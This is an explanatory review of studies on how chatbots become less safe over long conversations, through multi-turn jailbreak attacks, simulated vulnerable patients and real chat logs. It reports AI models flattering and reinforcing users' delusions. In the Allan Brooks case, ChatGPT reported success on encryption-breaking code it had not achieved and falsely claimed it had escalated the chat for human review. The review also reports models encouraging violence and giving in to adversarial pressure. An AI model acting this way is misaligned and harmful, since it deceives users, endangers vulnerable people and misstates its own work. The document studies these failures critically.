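In the shorter of two experiments, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the conversation continued from each of them until depth 11. This produced 2,048 paths, and the researchers repeated the process ten times for each model and request. Branching to depth 101 would be impossible, so the longer experiment followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

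| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% at the opening turn to 49% five turns later, and to 31% after another 45 turns. Each figure covers replies at a single point in the conversation, so the decline isn't explained by longer conversations having more chances to fail.

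The steep early fall resembles a Markov chain in which unsafe replies tend to follow unsafe replies, but a fixed tendency of this kind does not seem to be the only cause. A chain with fixed probabilities that fell this fast toward 31% would have nearly levelled off by about the 16th reply, but in the conversations for which the paper plots both sides, the chatbot's replies became less safe again near the end.

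To check whether the replies became less safe because the adversary became more hostile, Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard label the adversary's messages too. Many of the early ones were unsafe, but the safe share generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. The chatbot's replies still kept getting less safe, though they should have become safer if only the latest message mattered. The researchers think the earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the text the model reads, may make further concessions more likely.

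They don't claim that this is the cause, because the experiment never varies the number of turns, the adversary's messages and the chatbot's replies separately. A message that the classifier labels safe may also pursue the harmful goal indirectly. The mildness could even result from the chatbot's failure, since a user who already has part of an answer can ask for the rest in innocent words. The adversary's messages may therefore have become more effective even though they did not become more openly harmful.

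The percentages for these two requests are precise because they come from thousands of conversations, but they are weak evidence about other requests. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept, not an estimate of how common the decline is.

### One message compared with many

Tests of larger and newer models have been shorter. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn rates are percentages of attacks, not of conversations.

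| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The two tests ranked the models very differently. In the single-message test, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite nearly tied with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which was run without reasoning (the option to work through a problem before replying). In the multi-turn test, Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models and Grok the least. Turning Grok's reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, a larger difference than the gap between many pairs of models from rival companies.

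Attacks on all three Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Adding extra tries at the same requests would be very unlikely to lower success rates that much, so the two tests must differ in their material or in how they count success. The gap for any one model therefore doesn't measure how conversation affects it. The margins of error are probably also too narrow, because they treat attacks as independent even though each conversation contained nearly five on average.

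Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings inform its AI security products, such as Cisco AI Defense. The researchers tested the bare models, without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add. They took the success labels from an existing Cisco dataset and did not recheck them.

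For a closer comparison, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested the same 132 harmful goals in single messages and in longer conversations. Their test, HarmAmp, introduced in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, either stated the whole goal in one message or had a simulated user work through a plan toward it, with about four steps on average. From single messages to conversations, the share of goals for which WildGuard, another safety classifier, detected harmful help rose from 9.85% to 86.36% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

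Having more chances to fail explains little of this. Four independent replies, each with a 9.85% chance of failure, would produce at least one failure 34% of the time, far below the observed 86%. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives 3%, but the observed rate was 42%.

But the chatbot saw parts of the goal over four turns, not the same request repeated, and some of those parts may have looked acceptable on their own. It could therefore fail without becoming less careful, by not recognising where the parts were leading. Putting all the steps into a single message, as Laban and colleagues did with their maths and coding tasks, would show whether it matters that the goal is split across turns or only that it is split into parts. The four-turn test also used only goals that naturally break down into at least three stages, so the results are weaker evidence about simpler requests.

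*JMedEthicBench* tested 22 models using user messages that did not adapt to the models' replies. Other language models wrote these messages in advance for 2,345 three-turn conversations based on the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. The median safety score across the tested models still fell from about 9.5 to 5.5, where 10 is safest.

However, the first message is often harmless and the requests then escalate, so the first-turn score of 9.5 is a poor baseline. The median also hides large differences between models, because escalating requests did not produce this fall in all of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, while three models specialised in medicine fell below 4 by the third turn.

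### Could the judge be getting worse?

These results apply to ordinary use only if several assumptions are true. The judges must be right that replies become less safe. The conversation itself must cause this decline, not just the adversary's extra tries and better-chosen messages. Ordinary conversations must also contain whatever causes the decline, and the tested models must resemble the ones people use.

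A judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing unsafe replies and flagging safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = (share of unsafe replies caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A constant error rate in the judge distorts the level of the measured curve but leaves a flat curve flat. An error rate that changes during the conversation can create a false trend. Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe at every turn and the judge always catches 90% of them. If its false-alarm rate rises from 5% early on to 30% later, the measured unsafe share rises from 22% to 42%, although the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

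Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial context may influence a judge that reads the full conversation. Their only judge was Llama Guard, and they used no human reviewers. If the true share of unsafe replies had stayed at its initial 4%, Llama Guard would have needed to flag about two thirds of the safe replies by the end to produce the average they measured. An error that large seems unlikely, but smaller errors could account for some of the slow decline after the sixth reply.

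*JMedEthicBench* averaged the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, and compared the averages with human scores on 327 replies. The average was within two points of the human score for 76.5% of the replies. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about which models were safer overall (a correlation of 0.975) but only moderately about individual replies (0.64). Averages over many replies are therefore much more trustworthy than a judge's verdict on the turn where a conversation went wrong.

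### More tries, better tries or a worse chatbot

Even with a perfect judge, drift is hard to identify when the adversary adapts. The adversary gets many tries, which is repeated exposure, and it uses each refusal to choose its next message, in effect searching for one that works. A chatbot with no memory of the conversation and a constant level of caution would still fail more often as the search improved. Even the share of safe replies at each turn, the measure Salmani and Lewis used, can therefore fall without drift.

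*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this effect in 13 models acting as agents. The models could use software tools, for example to send data, so a failure was usually a forbidden action rather than a bad answer. One version of the adversary saw the agent's previous response before writing its next message, and the other did not. Every model failed more often when the adversary saw the response. The failure rate rose from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

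The researchers also varied the number of turns the adversary could use. GPT-4o failed 5% of the time with one turn, 11% with four, 17% with eight and 22% with no turn limit. If every turn had carried an independent 5% risk, the rate would have reached 19% at four turns and 34% at eight. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are much riskier than others, as in the tests of AI companions. It is not a sign of drift.

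Together, the two experiments show roughly how much each factor contributed to the increase. GPT-4o's failure rate rose by 17 points between one turn and the full conversation. Extra tries and the growing history together accounted for 6 of those points, measured with an adversary that couldn't see the chatbot's previous response. Letting the adversary see that response added the other 11. By the same subtraction, the adversary's adaptation accounts for between half and three quarters of the increase across all 13 models. The figures for the safest models are small whole numbers, so their shares are very approximate. Asif and colleagues correctly conclude that repeated sampling alone doesn't explain the added risk, but the share due to adaptation reflects a more effective adversary rather than a less careful chatbot.

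A cleaner design would give the adversary the same number of tries with and without a continuing conversation. The results in this table are invented.

| Condition | Tries | Adversary sees earlier replies | Chatbot sees earlier turns | At least one unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | No | No | 5% |
| Same message in 20 fresh conversations | 20 | No | No | 20% |
| New message in each of 20 fresh conversations | 20 | Yes | No | 45% |
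| One conversation of 20 turns | 20 | Yes | Yes | 55% |

Here, extra tries would account for 15 points, the adversary's learning for 25 and the chatbot's exposure to the conversation for 10. Comparing a single-turn test with a multi-turn test would show only the total difference of 50 points. For a fair comparison, the adversary has to restate any necessary facts in each fresh conversation. If researchers also want the failure rate at each turn, they must continue the long conversation after the adversary's first success.

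The adversary would still write different messages in the two 20-try conditions that allow learning, because it would be reacting to different replies. Researchers could also send its late messages in fresh conversations, with the facts restated, to see whether the history matters or the adversary has just found a better message.

None of the adversarial tests described here ran all these conditions, but a few studies compared some of them. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared single-message and multi-turn versions of methods that learn from the target model's replies. The multi-turn version did better for some tasks and models and worse for others, though later turns always uncovered some new failures. *CyberDualEval* (2026) either gave an agent a fresh start at each of three stages of a cybersecurity task or let it keep its earlier work. Keeping the history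 lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points, but this was a single run of 50, too small to rule out a larger effect or no effect.

The conversation history can also make a chatbot more cautious. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that explicit refusals can reinforce later ones, which fits the persistence that Simhi and colleagues measured. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), four models answered 20 consecutive prompts that sounded sensitive but were harmless. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56%, and Qwen2-VL's from just under 40% to 27%. The prompts changed from turn to turn, so the history may not be the only cause of these drops. Still, a long conversation doesn't always make a chatbot more likely to give in, so the last figure in the invented table could well have been lower than the one above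 it.

### From adversaries to ordinary users

Few people pursue a forbidden goal through 51 turns, but someone who wants reassurance or a particular medicine may ask again after a refusal and rephrase the question without meaning to get around the refusal. The important premise is therefore that persistence does damage even without an adversary's skill or intent.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, come closer to this situation. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious condition declares that they will treat themselves, asks for help with medication, and then asks two plausible follow-up questions with the same aim. The follow-ups were fixed in advance and identical for all eight models, so the test did not involve searching for more effective prompts. GPT-4o judged a reply unsafe if it helped the user carry out the plan, for example by recommending a drug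 or a dose.

Across 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, compared with 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This share was 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24.4% for Grok 4.3. Two physicians checked 400 conversations, and the judge's labels matched their final labels on 94.3% of replies. The judge missed some failures. It found an unsafe reply in 66.0% of these conversations, while the physicians found one in 70.5%.

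The wording of the follow-ups might explain this increase. A learning adversary or a faulty judge does not, and extra replies can't raise the unsafe share at a given turn. After a safe first reply, the unsafe share at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of question, and some chatbots recovered at turn 3. A few ordinary-sounding questions can therefore be enough to get unsafe advice, but the experiment can't show whether the chatbot's earlier replies contributed, because it did not put the same follow-ups, with the user's intention restated, into fresh conversations. The conversations were also synthetic and always involved an explicit plan to self-treat. Tests with simulated psychiatric patients address users whose risk emerges more gradually.

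The remaining premise, that the tested models resemble those in use, is weakest for the longest experiment. Salmani and Lewis's largest model has 26 billion parameters, and two of the three HarmAmp models have 8 billion or fewer. In *JMedEthicBench*, larger models scored higher within every family tested, although two of the medical models scored worse than the general models they were built from. Cisco's results show that stronger models can still fail often, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 2% of the full-length *BLINDSPOT* tests. None of these larger models was tested with 51 turns of pressure under the same conditions as the small ones.

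*DailySafe* provides some direct evidence about newer models in everyday conversations. It took 60 cases and changed one earlier user message so that a danger was either present or absent, leaving the final request and the chatbot's earlier replies the same. In one case, a vehicle was either too tall for a garage or low enough to fit. GPT-6 Sol supported the plan 17.2% of the time when the danger was present and 85.0% when it was absent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. These models usually used a safety-relevant fact from earlier in the conversation, at least when nobody was pressing them to ignore it.

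## Harm that builds up with vulnerable users

Users in red-team tests want something the chatbot should withhold, while many people who come to harm in long conversations ask only for comfort, agreement or company. A chatbot can usually give these safely, but its replies may keep strengthening the belief or habit that is making the person unwell.

In an invented example, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks a chatbot whether she might have left the iron on. The chatbot replies that she almost certainly switched it off. She feels better for ten minutes, then asks about the cooker, and then about the front door. Every reply is kind and probably true, but over the conversation she learns to deal with doubt by asking again.

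*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. The chatbot's reply strengthens a belief or habit, and the user's next message expresses it with more conviction. The chatbot's next reply draws on both that message and its own earlier agreement, so carry-over in the user and drift in the chatbot reinforce each other. The loop may strengthen a delusion (a false belief that evidence doesn't shift), hopelessness or dependence on the chatbot.

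A refusal would stop someone who deliberately seeks forbidden content from getting it, but in a loop there may be nothing to refuse, and the user usually doesn't know that anything is going wrong. Blanket disagreement would not help either. An anonymous referee in the study's *Peer Review File* pointed out that validating feelings and normalising unusual experiences are foundations of good therapy for psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. The trouble begins when a chatbot validates the belief itself. If someone feels watched, a chatbot can reasonably reply that this must be frightening, but not that they are right to suspect the neighbours.

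### Simulated patients

Weilnhammer's team looked for such loops with a test called SIM-VAIL, described in *Nature Medicine*. They created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities with each of six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania (a state of extreme energy, confidence and urgency), OCD and insecure attachment (which involves a strong fear of abandonment). The intents were to have a belief confirmed, to get reassurance and avoid a feared situation, to rely on the chatbot emotionally, to play down symptoms, to get permission or help for a risky action, and to glorify distress. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

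Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Its instructions ruled out direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, but also required it to write messages likely to produce a safety failure. SIM-VAIL is therefore still red-teaming, though the simulated users show symptoms instead of using tricks. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way. The median length was eight turns.

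Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored single turns. Both rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health dimensions, such as reinforcing harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and mishandling self-harm. Most of the results use one dimension, an overall score for "concerning behavior".

The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least concerning with those who had OCD. Of the six user intents tested, glorifying distress, relying on the chatbot and planning risky actions drew the worst replies, and seeking reassurance drew the mildest. Users with OCD mostly got fairly safe replies, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky action. The chatbots scored better when the researchers gave the same intents to a simulated healthy adult as a control.

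The kind of harm also varied, tending toward open harm to others and stigma with mania and psychosis, and toward dependence, avoidance and repeated reassurance with depression, OCD and insecure attachment. A filter for violent or suicidal content would probably miss the second kind. But the contrast between the two kinds accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the 13 scores, while a general scale from good to bad replies accounted for 62%.

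Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score of the nine chatbots, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family. Two of the comparisons, Claude 3.7 with 4.5 and GPT-4o with GPT-5, are between generations. The Gemini comparison is weaker evidence of progress because both models were versions of Gemini 2.5. All nine chatbots are now old.

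Claude's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Claude models also played the users and judged the replies. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. That is still better than GPT-5's score of 3.02, but Claude ran the audit that produced the 3.02, so the comparison mixes two graders. In another check, four models each judged their own replies more leniently than other judges did. However, when GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5.

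### The rise over ten turns

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. The rise was steepest with mania and psychosis, and came earliest when the user sought dependence or glorified their state. Each turn was scored separately, so the rise can't be explained by longer conversations giving the chatbot more chances to fail. The turn-level judge received only one message and its reply, so a growing transcript could not have distorted its scores, as it may have distorted Llama Guard's in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. But the simulated user adapted to what the chatbot wrote, so part of the rise may come from later messages being harder to handle.

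A clustering program sorted the 810 trajectories into four types:

- **Low risk:** the scores hardly rose.
- **Gradual escalation:** they climbed turn by turn.
- **Early escalation:** they jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** they rose and then fell again.

The boundaries between these types are loose. The researchers chose four types because that number gave the highest average silhouette width, a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect. But four groups scored only 0.32 and three scored 0.31, so the types are a convenient description of the data rather than four distinct processes.

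Ending a conversation at the first serious failure can also bias the averages in either direction. An average over the conversations still running makes the chatbot look safer than it is because the failed ones have dropped out, as in adversarial tests that stop at the first successful attack. For the clustering, the researchers filled in the missing turns by repeating the last score up to turn 10. This keeps the failures in the data, but a chatbot that would have recovered one turn later is counted as failing through turn 10. A conversation could be placed in the recovery group only if the simulated user continued it after the bad reply.

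After a referee raised this problem, the team continued the shortened conversations to ten turns. According to the *Peer Review File*, the average conversation score rose by 0.23 points and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same group, so early stopping did not create the main pattern. But the simulated user remained insistent in the continued conversations, so they can't show how many chatbots would have recovered if the user had calmed down.

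### Changing one message

The same referee's more basic objection was that rising scores do not prove there is a loop. A chatbot might escalate with any user in crisis, whatever that user writes. The researchers responded with two experiments that changed a single message and kept everything before it the same.

Both started from the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, provided at least one more turn followed. This gave 482 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was excluded as a tested chatbot because only two of its conversations qualified.

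To test the user's influence, the researchers went back to the message just before the bad reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote it so that the same person sounded less certain of the harmful idea, more open to help and less insistent. The chatbot then answered the original and rewritten messages separately, and its replies to the rewritten ones were much less concerning. The fresh reply to the original mattered because a reply picked for being unusually bad tends to look better on a second try anyway. The result rules out the possibility that the chatbot escalates regardless of how the user writes, though that was already very unlikely.

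To test the chatbot's own influence, the researchers kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one, again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated user wrote its next message under its original instructions, and the chatbot answered. A second branch continued from the original bad reply. Both branches ran for five more turns.

The branch with the safer reply stayed less concerning throughout. The *Peer Review File* gives the gap between the branches as 0.68 points at the next turn, then 0.74, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.42. The published summary is a linear model coefficient of β = −0.41, and the gap did not shrink significantly over time (P = 0.28).

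The average gap was about 0.63, which is a different quantity from that coefficient. A straight line through the five gaps starts at 0.82 when extended back to the changed turn and falls by 0.063 points per turn, so it would reach zero after about 13 turns. The starting value and the slope are both twice the published coefficients, as expected if the model coded the two branches as +1 and −1. Five turns are too few to tell whether the effect lasts or slowly fades.

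One better reply improved the next five by roughly half a point on a ten-point scale. This fits the tendency of language models to continue the pattern of their earlier replies. The better reply might also have changed what the user wrote next. Exploratory scores in the *Peer Review File* suggest that the simulated users pushed slightly less hard after the safer reply, by 0.12 points. The effect of the chatbot's words on the user's state is what makes the pattern a loop, but SIM-VAIL tests this effect only weakly because its simulated users were instructed to keep pushing.

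The experiment also erased the bad reply instead of correcting it, so in the safer branch neither the chatbot nor the simulated user saw the original words. A product could do the same only by catching a bad reply before it reaches the screen, which the researchers suggest. The experiment did not test what happens when a chatbot tells a person they are right to stop their medication and takes it back one turn later.

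### How good are the scores?

Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges from the conversations, each consisting of one user message and one reply. Their safety ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the model judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange, so the judge agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Neither correlation is high, so, as with *JMedEthicBench*, the averages are more trustworthy than any single turn's score.

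Few of the doctors were known to specialize in the subject. Six were family or general practitioners, 17 did not give a specialty, and none of the others reported psychiatry. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study scored a third of the full conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. Microsoft ran this part of the study as product development, and its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots.

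SIM-VAIL's simulated users wrote believable individual messages, but they did not behave like real patients. They were based on short clinical descriptions, kept pushing toward one goal, and never slept, talked to a friend or lost interest. Like Cisco, the researchers tested bare models instead of the finished apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compares the two, notes that the apps themselves are almost never tested. SIM-VAIL's scores are useful for comparing chatbots and finding weak spots, but they cannot show how often real conversations go wrong or how ten turns affect a person.

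### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. The conversation ran to more than 5,000 turns, in which he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. New York Times reporters analysed the transcript, and DT Next reprinted their account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

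Brooks first asked ChatGPT about pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video. When he remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript, sees this as the point where ChatGPT went from plain, accurate answers to flattery. Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he did not, and listed people without degrees who had changed the world.

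Each new claim built on the last. ChatGPT named the theory and suggested uses for it, including code-breaking. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to attack standard encryption. When they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Broken encryption would put the world in danger, so ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the authorities. He wrote to security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious the findings were, and later wrote that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

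By then, missing evidence was being treated as evidence for the discovery. Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual, and some of his friends had also started to believe in the discovery.

The user had enough doubt to ask ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. These checks were not independent, because they all went to the same chatbot, which processed a conversation history full of its own earlier assurances before it answered. If they had been independent, and each had had even a 10% chance of getting a frank answer, the chance of 50 reassurances in a row would have been about 0.5%.

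Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. He went back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange that the story was false.

The reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 parts of the original conversation, fewer than 20 messages each time, and asked for the next reply. Both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not necessarily the more sensible model. This suggests that the conversation history mattered more than the choice of model. The test was informal, though, and Brooks already had doubts when he questioned Gemini, which may have prompted a franker answer.

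In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He ran it through classifiers for this sort of behaviour that OpenAI had helped to develop with the MIT Media Lab. According to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was special.

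Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Adler makes a fair case that OpenAI had the means to notice. The percentages don't show how useful an alarm would have been, because that depends on how often the same classifiers flag harmless chats, for example when a reply is merely enthusiastic.

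ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks after his delusion had ended. When he wrote that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he pressed it on whether this was true, it said it had also raised a flag manually. A few hours later it wrote that the case was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". These claims were false, but Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found them convincing enough to ask the company. OpenAI confirmed by email that ChatGPT had no way to start a human review and could not see whether automatic flags existed.

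Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. A later one gave general advice about chatbot errors. Eventually a support agent acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

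ChatGPT offered Brooks a suicide hotline and suggested professional help only after he had stopped believing the illusion and wrote that his mental health was far worse. For weeks before that, he had sounded excited rather than distressed while the conversation was harming him.

Experts disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks rejects the cannabis explanation because he had used it for decades without such problems. The transcript shows that ChatGPT supplied most of the story's content and answered his doubts with reassurance, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without ChatGPT.

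### Nineteen users' chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their family's account. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people affected by such harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

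The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did. Gemini 3 Flash then applied the labels to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its agreement with the researchers' majority view was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 among the researchers. Agreement was much lower for some labels, such as 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

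More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it or helps develop it, without the pushback a friend might give.

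Users and the chatbot seem to have influenced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages, by the study's measure. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have written more of them and stayed longer.

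Two researchers hand-checked Gemini's labels on messages about suicide, self-harm or violence. They kept 69 of the 81 messages labelled as suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled as violent. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages that Gemini had missed.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
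| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped | 9.9% | 33.3% |

These chatbots were much more likely to discourage suicide than violence, perhaps because developers had trained them more heavily for suicide risk. One passage of the paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17%, but the paper's chart and the results summary on the team's website both give a third. The percentages are based on few messages from few people.

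All 19 people were in the study because something had gone wrong, so it can't measure how often chatbots cause harm. It also can't establish that sycophancy caused the delusions. That would require at least a comparison with people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, since their logs might contain just as much flattery. Moore and colleagues also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, and they present their findings as correlations.

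Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. These cases do not fill the gap, because the allegations come from one side and people who sue are even less representative of users than people who answer a survey.

Companies hold the data needed to estimate how often these harms occur, and OpenAI has published estimates of mental health problems among its users. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail and that OpenAI warned future figures may not be comparable. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's broader concern that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them.

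### Newer models in the same conversations

Researchers can also use the logs to test how a newer model would have replied. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 short conversation excerpts from 18 of the participants. They gave each model the real transcript up to a user's message and scored only its next reply. Every model replied to the same conversation because its own replies were never added to the history.

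| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Claims of love or friendship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did far better when the researchers ran it again. They had picked these parts of the conversations because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, and a second attempt is usually less extreme. The original app may also have used instructions or memories that the replay lacked. Comparing a new model with the original chats therefore exaggerates progress. GPT-5.4 still does much better than the second run of GPT-4o, which is the fairer comparison.

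Progress was uneven across the industry. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusional content, and Claude Opus 4.7 claimed love or friendship in 27.0% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

When the researchers added 350 more messages from the same conversation before the test, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of the effect remained after they allowed for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour in the history. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and claims of love or friendship by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

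Li and colleagues found no such effect when they padded the histories of conversations about six turns long, but their padding had no meaningful content. The extra messages in the replay contained weeks of one person's beliefs and distress, and a chatbot's replies. The replay therefore shows that a long real history matters, but not which part of it causes the harm.

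## How an early answer shapes the user's later decision

An early answer can affect a user's later decisions in at least four ways. After reading the reassurance at turn 1, the man with the sleeping tablets may judge everything else he learns against it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. He may not read the leaflet because he already has an answer. He may feel surer of a plan he had doubts about. And he may next ask when to take the second tablet, although without the first answer he would have asked whether to take it at all.

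### Starting from the chatbot's answer

In a trial published in September 2026, researchers tested anchoring by randomly assigning 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One group recorded its own judgment on each classroom problem before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third worked without AI. Both AI groups got the same 12 problems, with recommendations that agreed with experts on six and were misleading on the other six. An answer counted as correct only if both the teaching plan and the reason for it matched the experts' choice.

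When the advice was misleading, the teachers who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59) compared with those who saw the advice first. For example, if 40% of the advice-first group's answers had been correct, this ratio would put the judgment-first group at about 56%. The judgment-first group also had 0.40 times the odds of copying the misleading recommendation in full.

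One explanation is that the anchor was weaker. Another is that people defend an answer once they have written it down, in which case they should also resist good advice. When the advice was sound, the judgment-first group had 0.82 times the odds of a correct answer. That difference could easily be chance (the interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13), but the result does not rule out that judging first makes people less accurate when the advice is good.

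Experts move toward an AI suggestion too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts shifted their own estimates after seeing one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI suggestion − first estimate)

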